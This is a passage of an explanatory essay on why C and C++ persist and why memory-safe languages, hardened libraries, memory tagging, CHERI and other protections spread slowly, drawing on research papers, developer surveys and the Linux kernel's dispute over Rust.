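People who maintain C and C++ systems today say they stay with them because the tools, components and programmers are available, which is much the same reason the Defense Department gave for dropping its Ada rule. Switching costs are the costs of leaving a technology already in use, which for a software team include replacing the existing code, the tools and libraries that work with it, and the certificates that allow it into a car or an aircraft. If these costs are high enough, even a company that bears all the harm from its software's flaws could be right to keep its C++.

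### Replacing code that works

Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026) write in *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* that mature database systems contain millions of lines of heavily tuned code, and that rewriting them is often prohibitively expensive. They count 4.07 million lines of C and C++ in MySQL, a database behind many websites. If a programmer could translate and test 100 lines a day, a rate invented for illustration, the rewrite would take 40,700 working days, or about 185 years of one person's work. At $200,000 a year, it would cost $37 million and add no new features.

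*S3C2 Summit 2024-08* (Miller, Enck and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem at an August 2024 meeting of 14 practitioners from 10 US government agencies. Some wanted to move to Rust but found manual translation too costly and had no reliable tools to do it for them. AI systems could not yet do much of that work.

Old code also relies on undocumented behavior. When Unix starts a program, it stores the command-line words next to one another in memory. Redis, another widely used database, writes across all of them through a pointer to the first. Meignan--Masson and colleagues encountered this when they moved Redis to a processor that enforces the bounds of each pointer. Anyone translating Redis into Rust would also have to find and replace this code.

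A rewrite can also bring back bugs that the old program no longer had. Ubuntu 25.10, released in October 2025, included Rust versions of many basic commands. The Rust version of `date` accepted the option that prints when a file last changed, but ignored it and printed the current time. Ubuntu's update checker used that option, so some machines stopped looking for security updates until they received a fix. The bug did not involve memory, and no Rust compiler could have caught it.

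### Where two languages meet

A team can keep its old code and write only the new parts in Rust, but the parts then have to call one another. The Rust compiler cannot check what happens on the other side of such a call. In this example, Rust code asks a C function to fill in a name:

```rust
unsafe extern "C" {
    fn read_name(buffer: *mut u8, length: usize);
}

let mut name = [0u8; 16];
unsafe { read_name(name.as_mut_ptr(), 24) };
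```

The buffer holds 16 bytes, but the call passes a length of 24. The program still compiles, and the C function may write 8 bytes past the end, as `strcpy` did in `greet`. The C function could also keep the pointer and use it after Rust has freed the memory. The programmer has to rule out both errors by reading the C code or its documentation.

C++ is harder to connect to Rust than C is because C++ objects can depend on where they are in memory. In one common version of the C++ library, a short string contains a pointer to characters stored inside the string itself. Rust moves a value by copying its bytes to a new place, so the copied pointer would still point to the old place. Programmers either keep such strings behind a pointer or convert them when they pass between the two languages. Both take work, and conversion also takes time whenever the program runs.

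### Speed, memory and missing libraries

Some participants in the 2024 summit gave performance as a reason not to use Rust, but the evidence for this is weak. *Beyond Single-Vulnerability Evaluation* (Laramore, Spracklen and Jadliwala, 2026) cites earlier comparisons in which C, C++ and Rust ran at similar speeds. Speed is a better argument against garbage collection and against some of the checking tools programmers can add to C. In tests by Meignan--Masson and colleagues, software checks slowed lookups in LevelDB, a small database library, by up to 79%.

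On small devices, the supply of libraries is often a bigger obstacle than speed. A microcontroller may have only a few tens of kilobytes of memory, and Rust can run in that space without its standard library. But the chip's manufacturer usually supplies the drivers for its radio and sensors in C. For example, the standard Rust compiler could not produce code for the processor in the original ESP32, a cheap Wi-Fi chip found in many household devices, so the chip's manufacturer, Espressif, maintained a modified compiler. The ESP32's Wi-Fi driver is a compiled library that Rust programs have to call through a C interface. Herr, Morgus and colleagues (2022), in *Buying down risk*, describe programmers who feel they are reinventing the wheel when a Rust library they need does not exist.

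### Software that needs a certificate

Makers of cars, aircraft, medical devices and trains must show that their software meets safety standards. These standards require coding guidelines, which forbid or restrict risky features of a language. The usual set for C++ in cars is MISRA C++, which has 179 rules. Rust has no equivalent set, although MISRA's publisher has issued an addendum on how its C rules apply to Rust.

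In *MISRust*, Molz, Schneider and colleagues (2026) examined the reason for each of the 179 rules and judged whether that reason still held in Rust.

| Outcome | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| The rule concerns the C++ library or a feature that Rust lacks | 57 |
| Rust enforces the rule, even in unsafe code | 53 |
| Rust enforces the rule in safe code only | 36 |
| Programmers must still follow the rule in all Rust code | 22 |
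| The rule needs new wording for Rust | 11 |

A team that avoided unsafe blocks would still have to follow 33 of the 179 rules. Some of those 33 would be needed in any memory-safe language, such as taking care with rounding errors in decimal arithmetic. The 36 rules that apply again in unsafe code mostly concern raw pointers, lifetimes and the order of memory accesses, which are familiar sources of trouble in C. The researchers classified the rules by their own judgement, and a certifier could disagree. The classification also leaves out calls between Rust and C, which a car maker with existing C code could hardly avoid.

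Certifiers also want tool qualification, which is evidence that the compiler itself does not introduce errors. The Ferrocene project has obtained it for a Rust compiler under ISO 26262, the standard for cars, so this obstacle has shrunk. Another obstacle remains because one MISRA rule requires programs to conform to the international standard for C++, and Rust has no international standard.

Some participants in the 2024 summit said their review boards sometimes needed six to nine months to approve even an update to a certified library. Such a board would have far more to examine if a team switched to a new language.

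Participants from the space industry told Miller and colleagues about a more unusual worry, that Rust tends to report more errors and faults than C or C++ in high-radiation environments. Radiation can flip bits in memory, and one plausible explanation is that Rust's checks detect some of the damage. If a flipped bit changes position 3 of an array to position 67, Rust halts the program, whereas C may continue with the wrong data. Whether halting is better depends on what the program controls. The summit report gives no measurements and, under its confidentiality rules, doesn't identify who made the claim.

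### Sutter's 98% and Shostack's reply

If leaving C++ costs so much, making existing C++ safer may be a better investment. Herb Sutter, who then chaired the international C++ committee and worked for Microsoft, made the best-known case for this in *C++ Safety, In Context* (April 2024). He identifies four kinds of error to reduce: using data as the wrong type, going out of bounds, reading memory before anything has been stored in it, and using an object after its lifetime has ended. He argues that the resulting vulnerabilities must fall by at least 90% and that a 98% reduction would be enough.

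Sutter argues that a 100% reduction is unnecessary because programs in memory-safe languages have vulnerabilities too. By that point in 2024, public records listed 6 for Rust and 61 for C and C++ together. He adds that a 100% reduction would not be enough for security, since many attacks exploit stolen passwords or faulty logic. The last 2% would also be too expensive, because it would require a C++ that no longer works smoothly with today's C++ code. He estimates that new and updated code could reach a 98% reduction while remaining compatible with today's code, and that older code could get part of the way just by being recompiled.

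The counts of 6 and 61 are weak support for a target because they don't adjust for how much code exists in each language, and Sutter calls such counts an imprecise metric. Google's figures for Android suggest a much larger gap. Sarnacki (2026) reports in *Memory Safety Absolutists* that Google estimated about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of C and C++, and 0.2 per million lines of Rust. Cutting 1,000 by 98% leaves 20, a hundred times the Rust figure. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw in 5 million lines of fairly new code, so the true ratio between the languages could be quite different, but it would have to be a hundred times smaller for a 98% cut to match Rust.

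In *Sutter on Safety*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Adam Shostack objects to Sutter's use of the word "sufficient". Shostack, a threat-modelling specialist who spent a decade at Microsoft, treats it as an economic claim and complains that Sutter never explains why that level of safety is enough or who benefits from it. In Shostack's account, software companies earn large profits while their customers pay to track and install every patch. A level of safety that suits Microsoft's shareholders may therefore not suit its customers. Microsoft paid $38.8 billion in dividends in a year and put its spending on cloud security at about $1 billion.

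Shostack also reviews Sutter's reasons why some code cannot change. Shostack accepts as unavoidable that any change costs money. But Sutter also mentions code that nobody understands any more, code owned by a third party that refuses updates, and shared projects that reject changes. A company can pay people to understand or replace old code. A society can require a supplier to allow updates, although Shostack warns that governments should be very careful about rewriting contracts.

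The complaint is partly unfair, because Sutter does give a reason for 98%: it would bring C++ level with the languages that governments recommend. But that reason doesn't address who should pay for the remaining flaws. This matters because, as the invented release decision shows, a vendor that bears 5% of the harm will find switching too expensive at a much lower cost than its customers would.

### Checks in the C++ library, and safety profiles

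C++ programmers often store data in containers from the standard library, such as `vector`, a list that can grow. A hardened version of the library adds a bounds check to each access, so a request for the eleventh item of a ten-item list halts the program. To get these checks, programmers mostly just need to recompile their code.

Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) describes the largest known deployment of these checks. Google first turned them on in its tests, where developers fixed the bugs that turned up, then extended them to live services over several months. The average slowdown was 0.30%. The checks exposed more than 1,000 bugs, and fixing them cut one common type of crash by 30%. Google expects the checks to prevent 1,000 to 2,000 new bugs a year. The checks also disrupted an exercise in which Google staff played the attackers.

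Only five services opted out entirely, according to the engineers' own account, *Practical Security in Production* (Dionne, Shavrick and Varlamov, 2025), quoted in *C++26 is done!* (Sutter, 2026). Apple also uses a hardened library. The feature is part of C++26, the next version of the language standard. *C++26 is done (again)!* (Sutter, 2026) reports that this version failed its first international approval vote in 2026, mainly because of an unrelated feature, and that the committee finished a revised text in November.

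A hardened library protects only code that uses its containers. The function `greet` stores the name in a plain C array and copies it with `strcpy`, so the library's bounds checks would not stop its overflow. They don't stop use-after-free errors in general either. Out-of-bounds errors made up 40% of the memory-safety flaws that Google found attackers exploiting over about a decade, so bounds checks alone could stop at most roughly that share.

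Safety profiles would go further. A profile is a named set of rules that a programmer turns on for a piece of code, and the compiler rejects any code that breaks them. One profile might forbid unsafe type conversions, and another might require every variable to have a starting value. Apple has tried a similar approach on about 4 million lines of WebKit, the engine of its Safari browser. Apple's engineers told the C++ committee in March 2026 that their current rules would have prevented most past exploits.

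Standard profiles do not exist yet. According to the programmers' site wro.cpp (2026), the committee moved them from C++26 to C++29. In June 2026 a subgroup decided to write a full specification, which the committee may publish as a separate paper if it is late. A rival proposal, Safe C++, would add Rust-style ownership rules to the language. The C++ expert who writes as cor3ntin (2024) favoured it because researchers already know that such rules work. But existing code would have to be rewritten to satisfy them, and profiles are supposed to avoid that rewriting.

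### Memory tagging

Memory tagging puts the check in the processor. Most phones use designs from Arm, whose version of tagging divides memory into 16-byte blocks and gives each block a tag from 0 to 15. A pointer carries a matching tag in bits that the address doesn't need. The processor compares the two tags at every access and stops the program if they differ.

Suppose a program obtains 32 bytes with tag 5, and the memory after them has tag 9. A write that overflows the 32 bytes still carries tag 5, so it fails when it reaches the memory tagged 9. When the program frees the 32 bytes, the system gives them a new tag, say 12, so a use-after-free through an old pointer with tag 5 also fails.

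With only 16 tags, a wrong pointer will sometimes match by chance. *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)* (Noh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the chance of catching an error at 15 in 16. An attack that needs two chance matches succeeds once in 256 attempts, and each failure may crash the program and alert its developers. Tagging misses an overflow from one field of a record into another, because the whole record has one tag. An attacker who can learn the tags can also forge a matching pointer.

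The slowdown depends heavily on the chip. Noh and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 2% on Apple's M5 and 3% on a server processor from Ampere. On the fastest core of Google's Pixel 8 phone, in the strictest mode and with an older set of test programs, the average was 56%, and one program took 6.64 times as long. They traced that result to the way this core handles writes, which a later design could change. Arm's own design also reserves about 3% of memory for the tags. *Optimized Memory Tagging on AmpereOne Processors* (2025) puts the overall overhead on Ampere's servers in the mid single-digit percentages.

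Apple has gone furthest in using tags as a defence. *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes the system Apple introduced in September 2025 as the result of five years of work. It protects the kernel and more than 70 other processes on the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air, and the later M5 computers have it too. Apple found weaknesses in Arm's first version of tagging. For example, the processor did not check access to untagged memory, and in one mode it reported errors only after a delay that attackers could use. Apple worked with Arm on a stricter version and gave up chip area, speed and memory to run it all the time. Google offers tagging on Android only to users who opt in to extra protection.

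Apple's attack team tried to rebuild earlier real-world attacks to work against the new system and could not. Privacy Guides' *First Public Kernel Memory Exploit of on Apple's M5 Chip Found* (2026) reports that researchers at Calif, a security company, later built a working memory-corruption attack on an M5 despite the tags.

### CHERI and Fil-C

CHERI, a research design for processors, stops overflows every time rather than with some probability. It replaces each ordinary 64-bit pointer with a capability of 128 bits plus one hidden bit. The capability holds the address, the limits of the memory it may reach, and what the program may do there. The hidden bit shows whether the capability is valid, and the processor clears it if a program overwrites the capability with other data. A program can make a new capability only by narrowing one it already has. Stopping use-after-free takes an additional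 mechanism that withdraws old capabilities.

Meignan--Masson and colleagues moved several databases to both systems and measured the results.

| Database | Lines of C and C++ | Lines added for tagging | Slowdown with tagging | Lines added for CHERI | Slowdown with CHERI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redis | 281,000 | 61 | 1% | 140 | 5% |
| LevelDB, data in memory | 93,000 | 13 | 7% | 12 | 53% |
| MySQL | 4.07 million | 56 | 6% at most | Could not port | – |

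Both need far smaller changes than a rewrite. CHERI is slower largely because its pointers take up twice the space, so fewer fit in the processor's fast memory. The researchers used a prototype, and a commercial chip might be faster, but CHERI exists only on research hardware. A missing library can delay the move to a safer processor as easily as the move to a safer language. The researchers could not adapt MySQL to CHERI because it depends on OpenSSL, which nobody had yet adapted.

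Fil-C is a compiler for C and C++ that needs no special hardware. It tracks the memory each pointer may reach and adds a garbage collector. A program compiled with it halts on an out-of-bounds access or a use-after-free. According to Sarnacki, the program may also run several times slower, and it cannot link to libraries built with an ordinary compiler. These drawbacks would be acceptable in many everyday tools, but not in a kernel or an audio driver. Sarnacki points out that Rust is often a good fit for the programs Fil-C doesn't suit. Fil-C also leaves the flaws in the code, where they can still cause crashes.

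Combining several partial protections does not always work. Laramore and colleagues tested combinations of a safer dialect of C, a tool that tags pointers in software, and two memory allocators that guard against use-after-free. The dialect and the tagging tool crashed when used together. The best combinations covered five of six categories of memory error, and those five accounted for 99.8% of the recorded vulnerabilities of the types studied. That would meet Sutter's standard, but Rust was faster in seven of nine benchmarks, and in those seven the protected C programs took between 1.5 and 4.5 times as long. The tests did not include hardened C++ libraries or tagging in hardware, which slow programs down much less.

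### What gradual adoption leaves to pay

Herr and colleagues recommended writing new components in Rust and leaving most old code in place, as Android and Linux now do. This avoids most of the work of translating old code and protects new code, where flaws are most common. It does not reduce the work of connecting Rust to C++, because each Rust component in a C++ program adds another place where the two languages must interact.

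Google is paying for work on that problem. The Rust Foundation's *Rust/C++ Interop Initiative* (2026) reports that an engineer named Teor began in February 2026 to collect the difficulties programmers face when they combine Rust and C++. By September the list had 40 problems and use cases, and the project had analysed eight in detail. Three major tools, Crubit, cxx and Zngur, generate much of the connecting code, and many teams have built their own. Adopting a tool takes so much investment that users tend to stay with the one they have, so a team that keeps its C++ code and connects it to Rust may find it hard to change tools later.

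Certification costs also remain. A car maker that adds Rust to a C++ product needs a qualified compiler for each language and rules for calls between the two languages. On small devices, a Rust programmer still depends on whatever the chip's manufacturer supplies.

Staying with C++ also has recurring costs. cor3ntin notes that a team has to keep fuzzing its code for as long as the product is in use. cor3ntin also expects certification and documentation to become more expensive as regulators pay closer attention. The hypothetical $37 million rewrite of MySQL would pay for itself in a little over seven years if it saved $5 million a year in testing and patching, but would take 37 years if it saved $1 million a year. The case for switching therefore depends on how long a system will stay in use, and much systems software lasts for decades.

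Switching costs cannot explain why bounds checks took so long to reach existing C++ code. Google had to rewrite little of its code to add them, and Microsoft's compiler had offered similar checks long before. According to slides published by LLVM (2025), the project behind one of the main C++ compilers, Google's engineers had waited because they thought the checks would add too much overhead to live services.

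## The view that developers and organisations choose on other grounds

A third view of slow adoption is that programmers and managers choose languages and tools by what they know, what their colleagues use and what somebody has asked them for, and that security seldom decides the choice. On this view, the delay in adopting bounds checks at Google is typical. Google's engineers put them off because of a belief about overhead that turned out to be wrong, or at least out of date. Neither switching costs nor the market explains the delay well, because the engineers had little code to rewrite and Google bore the consequences of its own crashes.

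### How programmers choose a language

*Empirical Analysis of Programming Language Adoption* (Meyerovich and Rabkin, 2013) combines surveys of between 1,000 and 13,000 programmers with records of more than 200,000 projects on SourceForge, then the main host for open-source software. In one survey, 1,679 people, 92% of them professionals, rated how strongly each of 14 factors had influenced their choice of language for their latest project. Asking about a real decision leaves respondents less room to describe their ideals than asking what matters to them in general.

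| Rank of 14 | Factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | Open-source libraries |
| 2 | Existing code that the project extends |
| 3 | The group already uses the language |
| 4 | The programmer knows it |
| 5 | The team knows it |
| 6 | Performance |
| 10 | Safety and correctness |
| 14 | Simplicity |

More than 60% of respondents gave libraries medium or strong importance, while 25% gave simplicity that much importance. Correctness mattered more in companies with over 100 employees, but so did existing code.

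The first two factors are switching costs. The next three concern familiarity, which is harder to classify. The effort of learning a language cannot be the only reason familiarity matters, because programmers would then rarely learn new ones, and 21% of respondents had learned the main language of their latest project while working on it. Respondents of all ages knew about six languages well, so they must forget old languages roughly as fast as they learn new ones. A new language therefore has to displace one that a programmer already uses.

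Meyerovich and Rabkin also asked 96 professionals about static types, which let a compiler catch some errors before a program runs. Only 36% saw the value of static types, compared with 62% for unit tests, which run small parts of a program and check the results. Only 8% thought that static types were mainly useful for finding bugs. This is a bad sign for the adoption of Rust, which relies on compile-time checks to prevent use-after-free. But the respondents were taking a web-programming course in Ruby, a language without such checks, and C++ programmers might have answered differently.

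The surveys date from around 2012, three years before the first stable release of Rust, and most respondents to the one behind this ranking found it through technology news sites. "Safety and correctness" covered errors of every kind, not just memory errors. The ranking shows how programmers chose among the languages of the time, but it doesn't measure how much weight they give to memory safety now.

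### Why an avoided attack persuades nobody

Everett Rogers, a sociologist whose work shaped research on how new ideas spread, used the term "preventive innovation" for something people adopt now to make an unwanted event less likely later, such as seat belts or vaccines. In *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, Rogers (2002) wrote that such innovations spread rather slowly, partly because the reward comes late. *Healthy Food as a New Technology* adds that the reward may never come. *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010) gives burglar alarms, flood insurance and low-salt diets as examples.

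Suppose, for illustration, that attackers seriously damage 10% of products written in C++ each year, and 3% of those written in Rust. If 100 teams switch to Rust, 97 of them see no such attack in the first year, but 90 would have seen none anyway. The switch protected the other 7, but they have no way of knowing it. The 3 that are attacked may conclude that Rust doesn't work. All 100 teams had to learn Rust's ownership rules, and they noticed that effort in the first week.

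*Socio-PLT* (Meyerovich and Rabkin, 2012) applies Rogers's theory to programming languages. Rogers found that people adopt an innovation more readily if it improves on what they have, fits their needs and beliefs, is simple, is easy to try, and has results they can see. Meyerovich and Rabkin say that language designers concentrate on improving on existing languages, and that the benefits are particularly hard to see because programmers try out a new language on a small program, where strict checking helps least.

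Better information may not speed adoption much. Meyerovich and Rabkin describe a 1992 study of HIV prevention in several American cities. Most people in the surveyed bars already knew how to protect themselves, but between 31% and 49% of those at risk had done something extremely dangerous in the previous two months. The researchers asked bartenders to identify popular customers, then trained those customers to recommend safer behaviour to their friends. Dangerous behaviour fell by 15% to 24% on average. The parallel is loose because teams rather than individuals choose languages, but it suggests that a respected colleague may persuade developers more effectively than a government advisory.

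Large companies can measure the benefit of memory-safe languages more easily than small ones. Google has millions of lines of code in both C++ and Rust and can count the flaws in each, while a team with one product cannot observe the attacks it avoided. This may be another reason why the platform owners adopted these languages first, besides bearing a larger share of the harm.

### How Java spread

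If programmers resist memory safety because its benefit is invisible, they should accept it readily when it comes with benefits they can see. Java is the best test of this. Sun Microsystems released the first full version in January 1996, with array bounds checks and garbage collection that programmers could not turn off. Between 2000 and 2010, about 20% of SourceForge projects used Java, more than any other language in Meyerovich and Rabkin's data. Its share was between 10% and 30% in 70% of project categories, so its popularity was not confined to a few kinds of software.

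Many of the features that made Java safe also saved programmers time. A Java program stops at a faulty memory access and reports the line number, whereas a C program often crashes far from the mistake. In *Comparing Observed Bug and Productivity Rates for Java and C++* (1999), Geoffrey Phipps recorded the work on two real projects and found two to three times as many bugs per line in C++ as in Java. Productivity, in lines of code per minute, was also 30% to 200% higher in Java. These figures come from a single programmer, so they are an example of the gain rather than a reliable estimate of its size.

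Java did well on Rogers's other criteria too. Its syntax resembled that of C and C++, the tools were free, and the same compiled program could run on Windows, Unix and the Mac. Sun did advertise security, because early Java programs ran inside web pages and browsers had to contain code from strangers. Memory safety helped them do this, so it supported a feature that users could see.

Java's adoption had other causes too. Sun and IBM spent heavily on it, and it arrived just as companies were starting to write software for the web, where they had little old code to replace. It was almost never used in kernels and drivers, where garbage collection was unacceptable. Ada is a rough comparison because it was largely memory-safe and had a government mandate. Meyerovich and Rabkin group it with other committee designs that were complex, hard to implement and widely disliked. The two histories suggest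 that safety neither gets a language adopted nor prevents its adoption.

### What programmers report about Rust

Some developers praise Rust for reasons other than safety. Zeng and Crichton (2019), in *Identifying Barriers to Adoption for Rust through Online Discourse*, started with 424 popular posts on two programming forums and selected 50 that described people's experience of the language. Of the 18 that were experience reports or comparisons with other languages, seven praised Rust for eliminating run-time errors and six praised Cargo, the tool that downloads libraries and builds programs. At the time, the front page of Rust's website promoted safety and speed but did not mention Cargo.

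The second most common complaint in the 18 articles, after trouble with compiler versions, was about the borrow checker, the part of the compiler that enforces the ownership rules. One programmer wanted to change both halves of an array of video data at the same time. The compiler rejected the code because it had two references that could both change the same array. The standard library had a function that splits an array safely, but the programmer had not found it. Zeng and Crichton concluded that such solutions often exist but that newcomers struggle to find them.

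Only one of the 50 posts Zeng and Crichton studied was mainly about adding Rust to an existing system. They took this as a sign that most users found integration too much work, although people may write more about new projects. They chose the posts by hand from those with the most votes, which favours popular opinions.

*2024 State of Rust Survey Results* (Rust Survey Team, 2025) reports that about 31% of those who didn't use Rust said it looked too difficult, but the most common reason for not using it was that they had not had the chance to try it. Among former users, 36% had stopped for reasons outside their control. JetBrains (2026), which makes programming tools, found a similar gap between interest and opportunity, with 65% of its respondents using Rust for hobby or side projects and 26% using it professionally.

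The Rust Survey Team's *2025 State of Rust Survey Results* (2026) cover 7,156 responses from November and December 2025. Masiero's *Rust developers criticize complexity and lack of support* reports that the most common worry, at 42.1%, was that the technology industry would not use Rust enough. Another 41.6% feared that the language was becoming too complex. Slow compilation was the leading everyday problem, at 27.3%. However, 48.8% said their employer made real use of Rust, up from 45% in the Rust Survey Team's 2024 survey and about 38% in 2023.

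These surveys also contain evidence that security persuades some people. According to the Rust Foundation's *2025 in Review*, three-quarters of Rust users in the 2024 survey called security a key reason for their choice. Employers' main reason was the ability to build relatively correct and bug-free software. But about 92% of the respondents already used Rust, so the survey mostly covers people whom the argument for safety did persuade and provides little evidence about everyone else.

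### Misconceptions among embedded developers

*We just did not have that on the embedded system* (Ma, Kaufman and colleagues, 2025) studied student teams with strong reason to care about security. In a yearly contest run by the American research organisation MITRE, teams build a small device, such as a car key or an insulin pump, and then attack one another's designs. The study examined all 47 designs that reached the attack phase in 2023 and 2024, and included interviews with 22 participants.

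Five of the 20 teams in 2023 wrote mainly in Rust, but only two of the 27 in 2024 did. The chip maker supplied its drivers only in C, and in 2024 this code was often too large to fit in the device's memory alongside a team's Rust code. Anyone switching languages on a small device faces this kind of obstacle. Participants also mentioned unfamiliarity with Rust and the time it takes to learn. One, who had a collection of some 800 commercial devices, said that "no one in their right mind would use Rust" for such products.

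That opinion may be out of date. *Embedded Rust or C Firmware?* (2026) followed two teams that built the same industrial device in parallel, one using Rust and the other C, and judged Rust a safe choice today. *Where the SRAM Goes* (2026) notes that Tock, an operating system written in Rust for small devices, runs on more than 10 million of them.

Five participants who had not used Rust overestimated its safety, for example by thinking it won't let a programmer write an unsafe function. They overlooked unsafe blocks, which any Rust program needs to call the chip maker's C drivers.

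Only two of the 47 teams in the contest turned on the stack canary, a secret value in front of a return address, although a C programmer can do so with a single compiler option. Some participants knew what a canary was but thought they would have to insert the instructions by hand. Twenty-one of the 22 believed that a standard option for marking the stack as non-executable would work on their chips, where it has no effect unless the program also configures the hardware.

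The participants were students, many of them new to small devices. Working engineers may know more, but their products don't suggest it. Ma and colleagues cite large collections of commercial device software in which fewer than 0.2% of samples had stack canaries.

### Warnings that programmers ignore

A team can adopt a code analysis tool more easily than a new language, since it can run the tool on its existing code. For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Brittany Johnson and colleagues interviewed 20 developers about these tools. All 20 thought the tools were worth using. False alarms and badly explained warnings were among the main reasons they gave for not using them more.

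Al Bessey and colleagues encountered the same problem when selling Coverity, a product they had developed from a Stanford research tool. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010), they reported that customers began to ignore the tool when more than about 30% of its warnings were false. A programmer who has just dismissed several false alarms expects the next warning to be false too. If it describes a complicated but genuine flaw, the programmer may label it false without following the explanation, and then trust the tool even less. Customers who measured their progress by a falling number of reported bugs also disliked upgrades that found more of them.

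Colleagues seem to influence developers' use of security tools more than the quality of the tools does. Witschey, Zielinska and colleagues, in *Quantifying Developers' Adoption of Security Tools*, surveyed developers from 14 companies and five mailing lists and identified 39 predictors of whether someone used security tools. Emerson Murphy-Hill, who led the research, said in Dark Reading's *What Drives A Developer To Use Security Tools* that the strongest predictor was whether developers had seen someone they knew use the tool. Encouragement from managers also made a difference. However, a survey cannot rule out that security-minded people choose to work together.

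### Security on request

Alena Naiakshina and colleagues tested whether programmers secure data when nobody mentions it. In laboratory studies published in 2017 and 2018, they asked 40 computer-science students to write the registration code for a social network. Secure code stores each password only in a scrambled form that an intruder cannot easily reverse. They told half the students to store passwords securely and didn't mention security to the other half. None of the students in the group that wasn't told stored the passwords securely.

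Many participants in an earlier study said afterwards that they would have done better for a real company. So in 2019 the researchers posed as a company and hired 43 freelance developers online for a similar job, paying some €100 and others €200. Eighteen delivered code that stored passwords as plain text, and most of these had received no instruction about security. When the researchers asked the 18 for secure storage, three used Base64, an encoding that anyone can easily reverse. Doubling the fee made no significant difference.

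A higher fee does not reward security in particular. *Security Incentivization* (Rass, Pinzger and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward that did. In the study, 84 software-engineering students worked in 14 teams, each of which built a multiplayer Android game over a semester. The reward was bonus points, not the micropayments mentioned in the study's title. Students could earn up to 20 points on top of a possible 200, enough to raise a final mark by one grade. Eight teams could earn the bonus by improving their results on three security scanners, and six by improving their general code quality.

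The security bonus depended on how much a team reduced its number of issues per line of code. If a team cut this from 0.10 to 0.06 between two assessments, a 40% reduction, each member received 4 of the 10 points available for that stage. Across the project, the median was 0.05 issues per line in the teams with the bonus and 0.08 in the others. Both groups received the same scanner reports, so the difference came from the reward rather than from better information.

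That difference was statistically significant (p = 0.034), but with only 14 teams, chance could still account for a good part of it. The scanners also counted some faults that had nothing to do with security. And people who earn points for reducing the number of faults a scanner counts may do so without making the program much safer. Bessey's customers had also found an easier way to do well on their own measure, since they preferred a falling bug count to a better tool.

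### Who maintains the Rust code in Linux

Linux kernel developers argued publicly over Rust, mostly about the work involved rather than safety. Maintainers often change the kernel's internal C functions, and by custom, whoever changes one also repairs all the code that calls it. Rust drivers call these functions through wrappers, which are Rust code that presents a C function in a form the Rust compiler can check. A change to a C function may break its wrapper, and the custom then requires a C programmer to repair Rust code.

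At a developers' conference in May 2024, Ted Ts'o, who maintains a widely used Linux file system, told Rust developers, "You're not going to force all of us to learn Rust." He said he would keep improving the C code and they would have to repair whatever broke. In August, Wedson Almeida Filho, one of the leaders of Rust for Linux, left the project after nearly four years, citing a lack of energy for "nontechnical nonsense".

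The dispute escalated in January 2025 over a wrapper for the functions that let devices read and write memory directly. Christoph Hellwig, who maintained the C functions, refused to accept it. He argued that a kernel in two languages would be much harder to maintain as a whole, compared the spread of a second language to a cancer, and wanted Rust driver developers to deal with the C functions separately in each driver. Danilo Krummrich, a Rust for Linux developer, replied that the wrapper had its own directory and that the Rust developers would maintain it. One shared wrapper would also be less work than a separate copy in every driver.

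Hector Martin, who led the effort to run Linux on Apple's computers, called on Linus Torvalds, the head of the Linux project, to overrule Hellwig, and took the dispute to social media. Torvalds objected to the campaign, and Martin resigned as a maintainer. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases, supported Rust because he expected it to give maintainers more time for difficult problems. Most of the bugs he saw came from small mistakes in C, such as overwritten memory and forgotten error checks, and many of these cannot occur in Rust.

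Later in February, Torvalds ruled that no maintainer had to deal with Rust, but that maintainers who chose not to could not control how Rust programmers used the C functions. Hellwig gave up the post, and the wrapper was merged. That December, the maintainers declared the Rust experiment over.

Both sides had good reasons. A C maintainer would have extra work for years, while the benefit of fewer flaws would go mostly to people who use phones and servers. A promise by the Rust developers to do the repairs depends on their willingness to stay, and Almeida Filho had just left. But if each maintainer could refuse on these grounds, no Rust driver could use the kernel's shared functions. Torvalds's rule assigns the repairs to the people who want Rust. The rule will become harder to maintain as distributions enable the language, because a C change that breaks a Rust driver will then break users'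 computers.

### Whether this is the market explanation again

An economist could accept most of these findings without seeing a new cause in them. Customers don't pay for security, so managers don't ask for it, and programmers deliver what managers ask for. The freelancers who stored plain-text passwords treated their client as a software vendor treats buyers who can judge only the price and the user interface. The bonus points changed the students' behaviour without teaching them anything new. Even the Linux dispute involved an externality, since the maintainers would have taken on a burden for other people's benefit.

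Incentives don't fully explain slow adoption, because even people with strong incentives skip easy precautions. The contest teams competed on security for months, yet 45 of 47 left out a protection that needed one compiler option. Google bore the losses from its own crashes and still overestimated the overhead of bounds checks. Ts'o opposed the extra work even though his employer, Google, was investing heavily in Rust at the time. Developers don't automatically share their employer's incentives, and they can't act on an option they misunderstand.

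The market may still explain some of the ignorance, because universities teach what employers ask for. Only about 3% of respondents to the Rust Survey Team's 2024 survey had learned Rust from a university course or its materials. Stronger demand for security would probably change what programmers know over decades, but their knowledge is fixed within a single project and limits what any incentive can achieve. A law that made device makers pay for the harm caused by flaws in their devices would give them a reason to look for protections like the stack canary. But a chip maker that turned the canary on by default in its tools would protect the same devices even if their programmers had never heard of it.

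## The view that low investment was reasonable

A company may also be right to delay if insecure software does little harm. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko made this case in his 2019 essay *Cybersecurity Is Not Very Important*. Many security specialists disliked the essay, but a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog expressed more agreement than disagreement.

### Odlyzko's defence of the bean counters

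Odlyzko begins by pointing out that the remedies are old. In 1970, the Ware Report, an early American study of computer security, called for systems that were secure from the ground up. In a 2019 interview with Communications of the ACM, Odlyzko gave the kind of flaw found in `greet` as an example, saying that "we know how to eliminate the continuing vulnerability to buffer overruns" but that nobody has completely done so.

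His second premise is that companies left most of these remedies unused. In the essay's introduction, which the blog post *StickyTape and Cybersecurity* (2019) reproduces, he writes that spending on security rose only gradually over several decades, and that companies issued minor patches and did no fundamental re-engineering.

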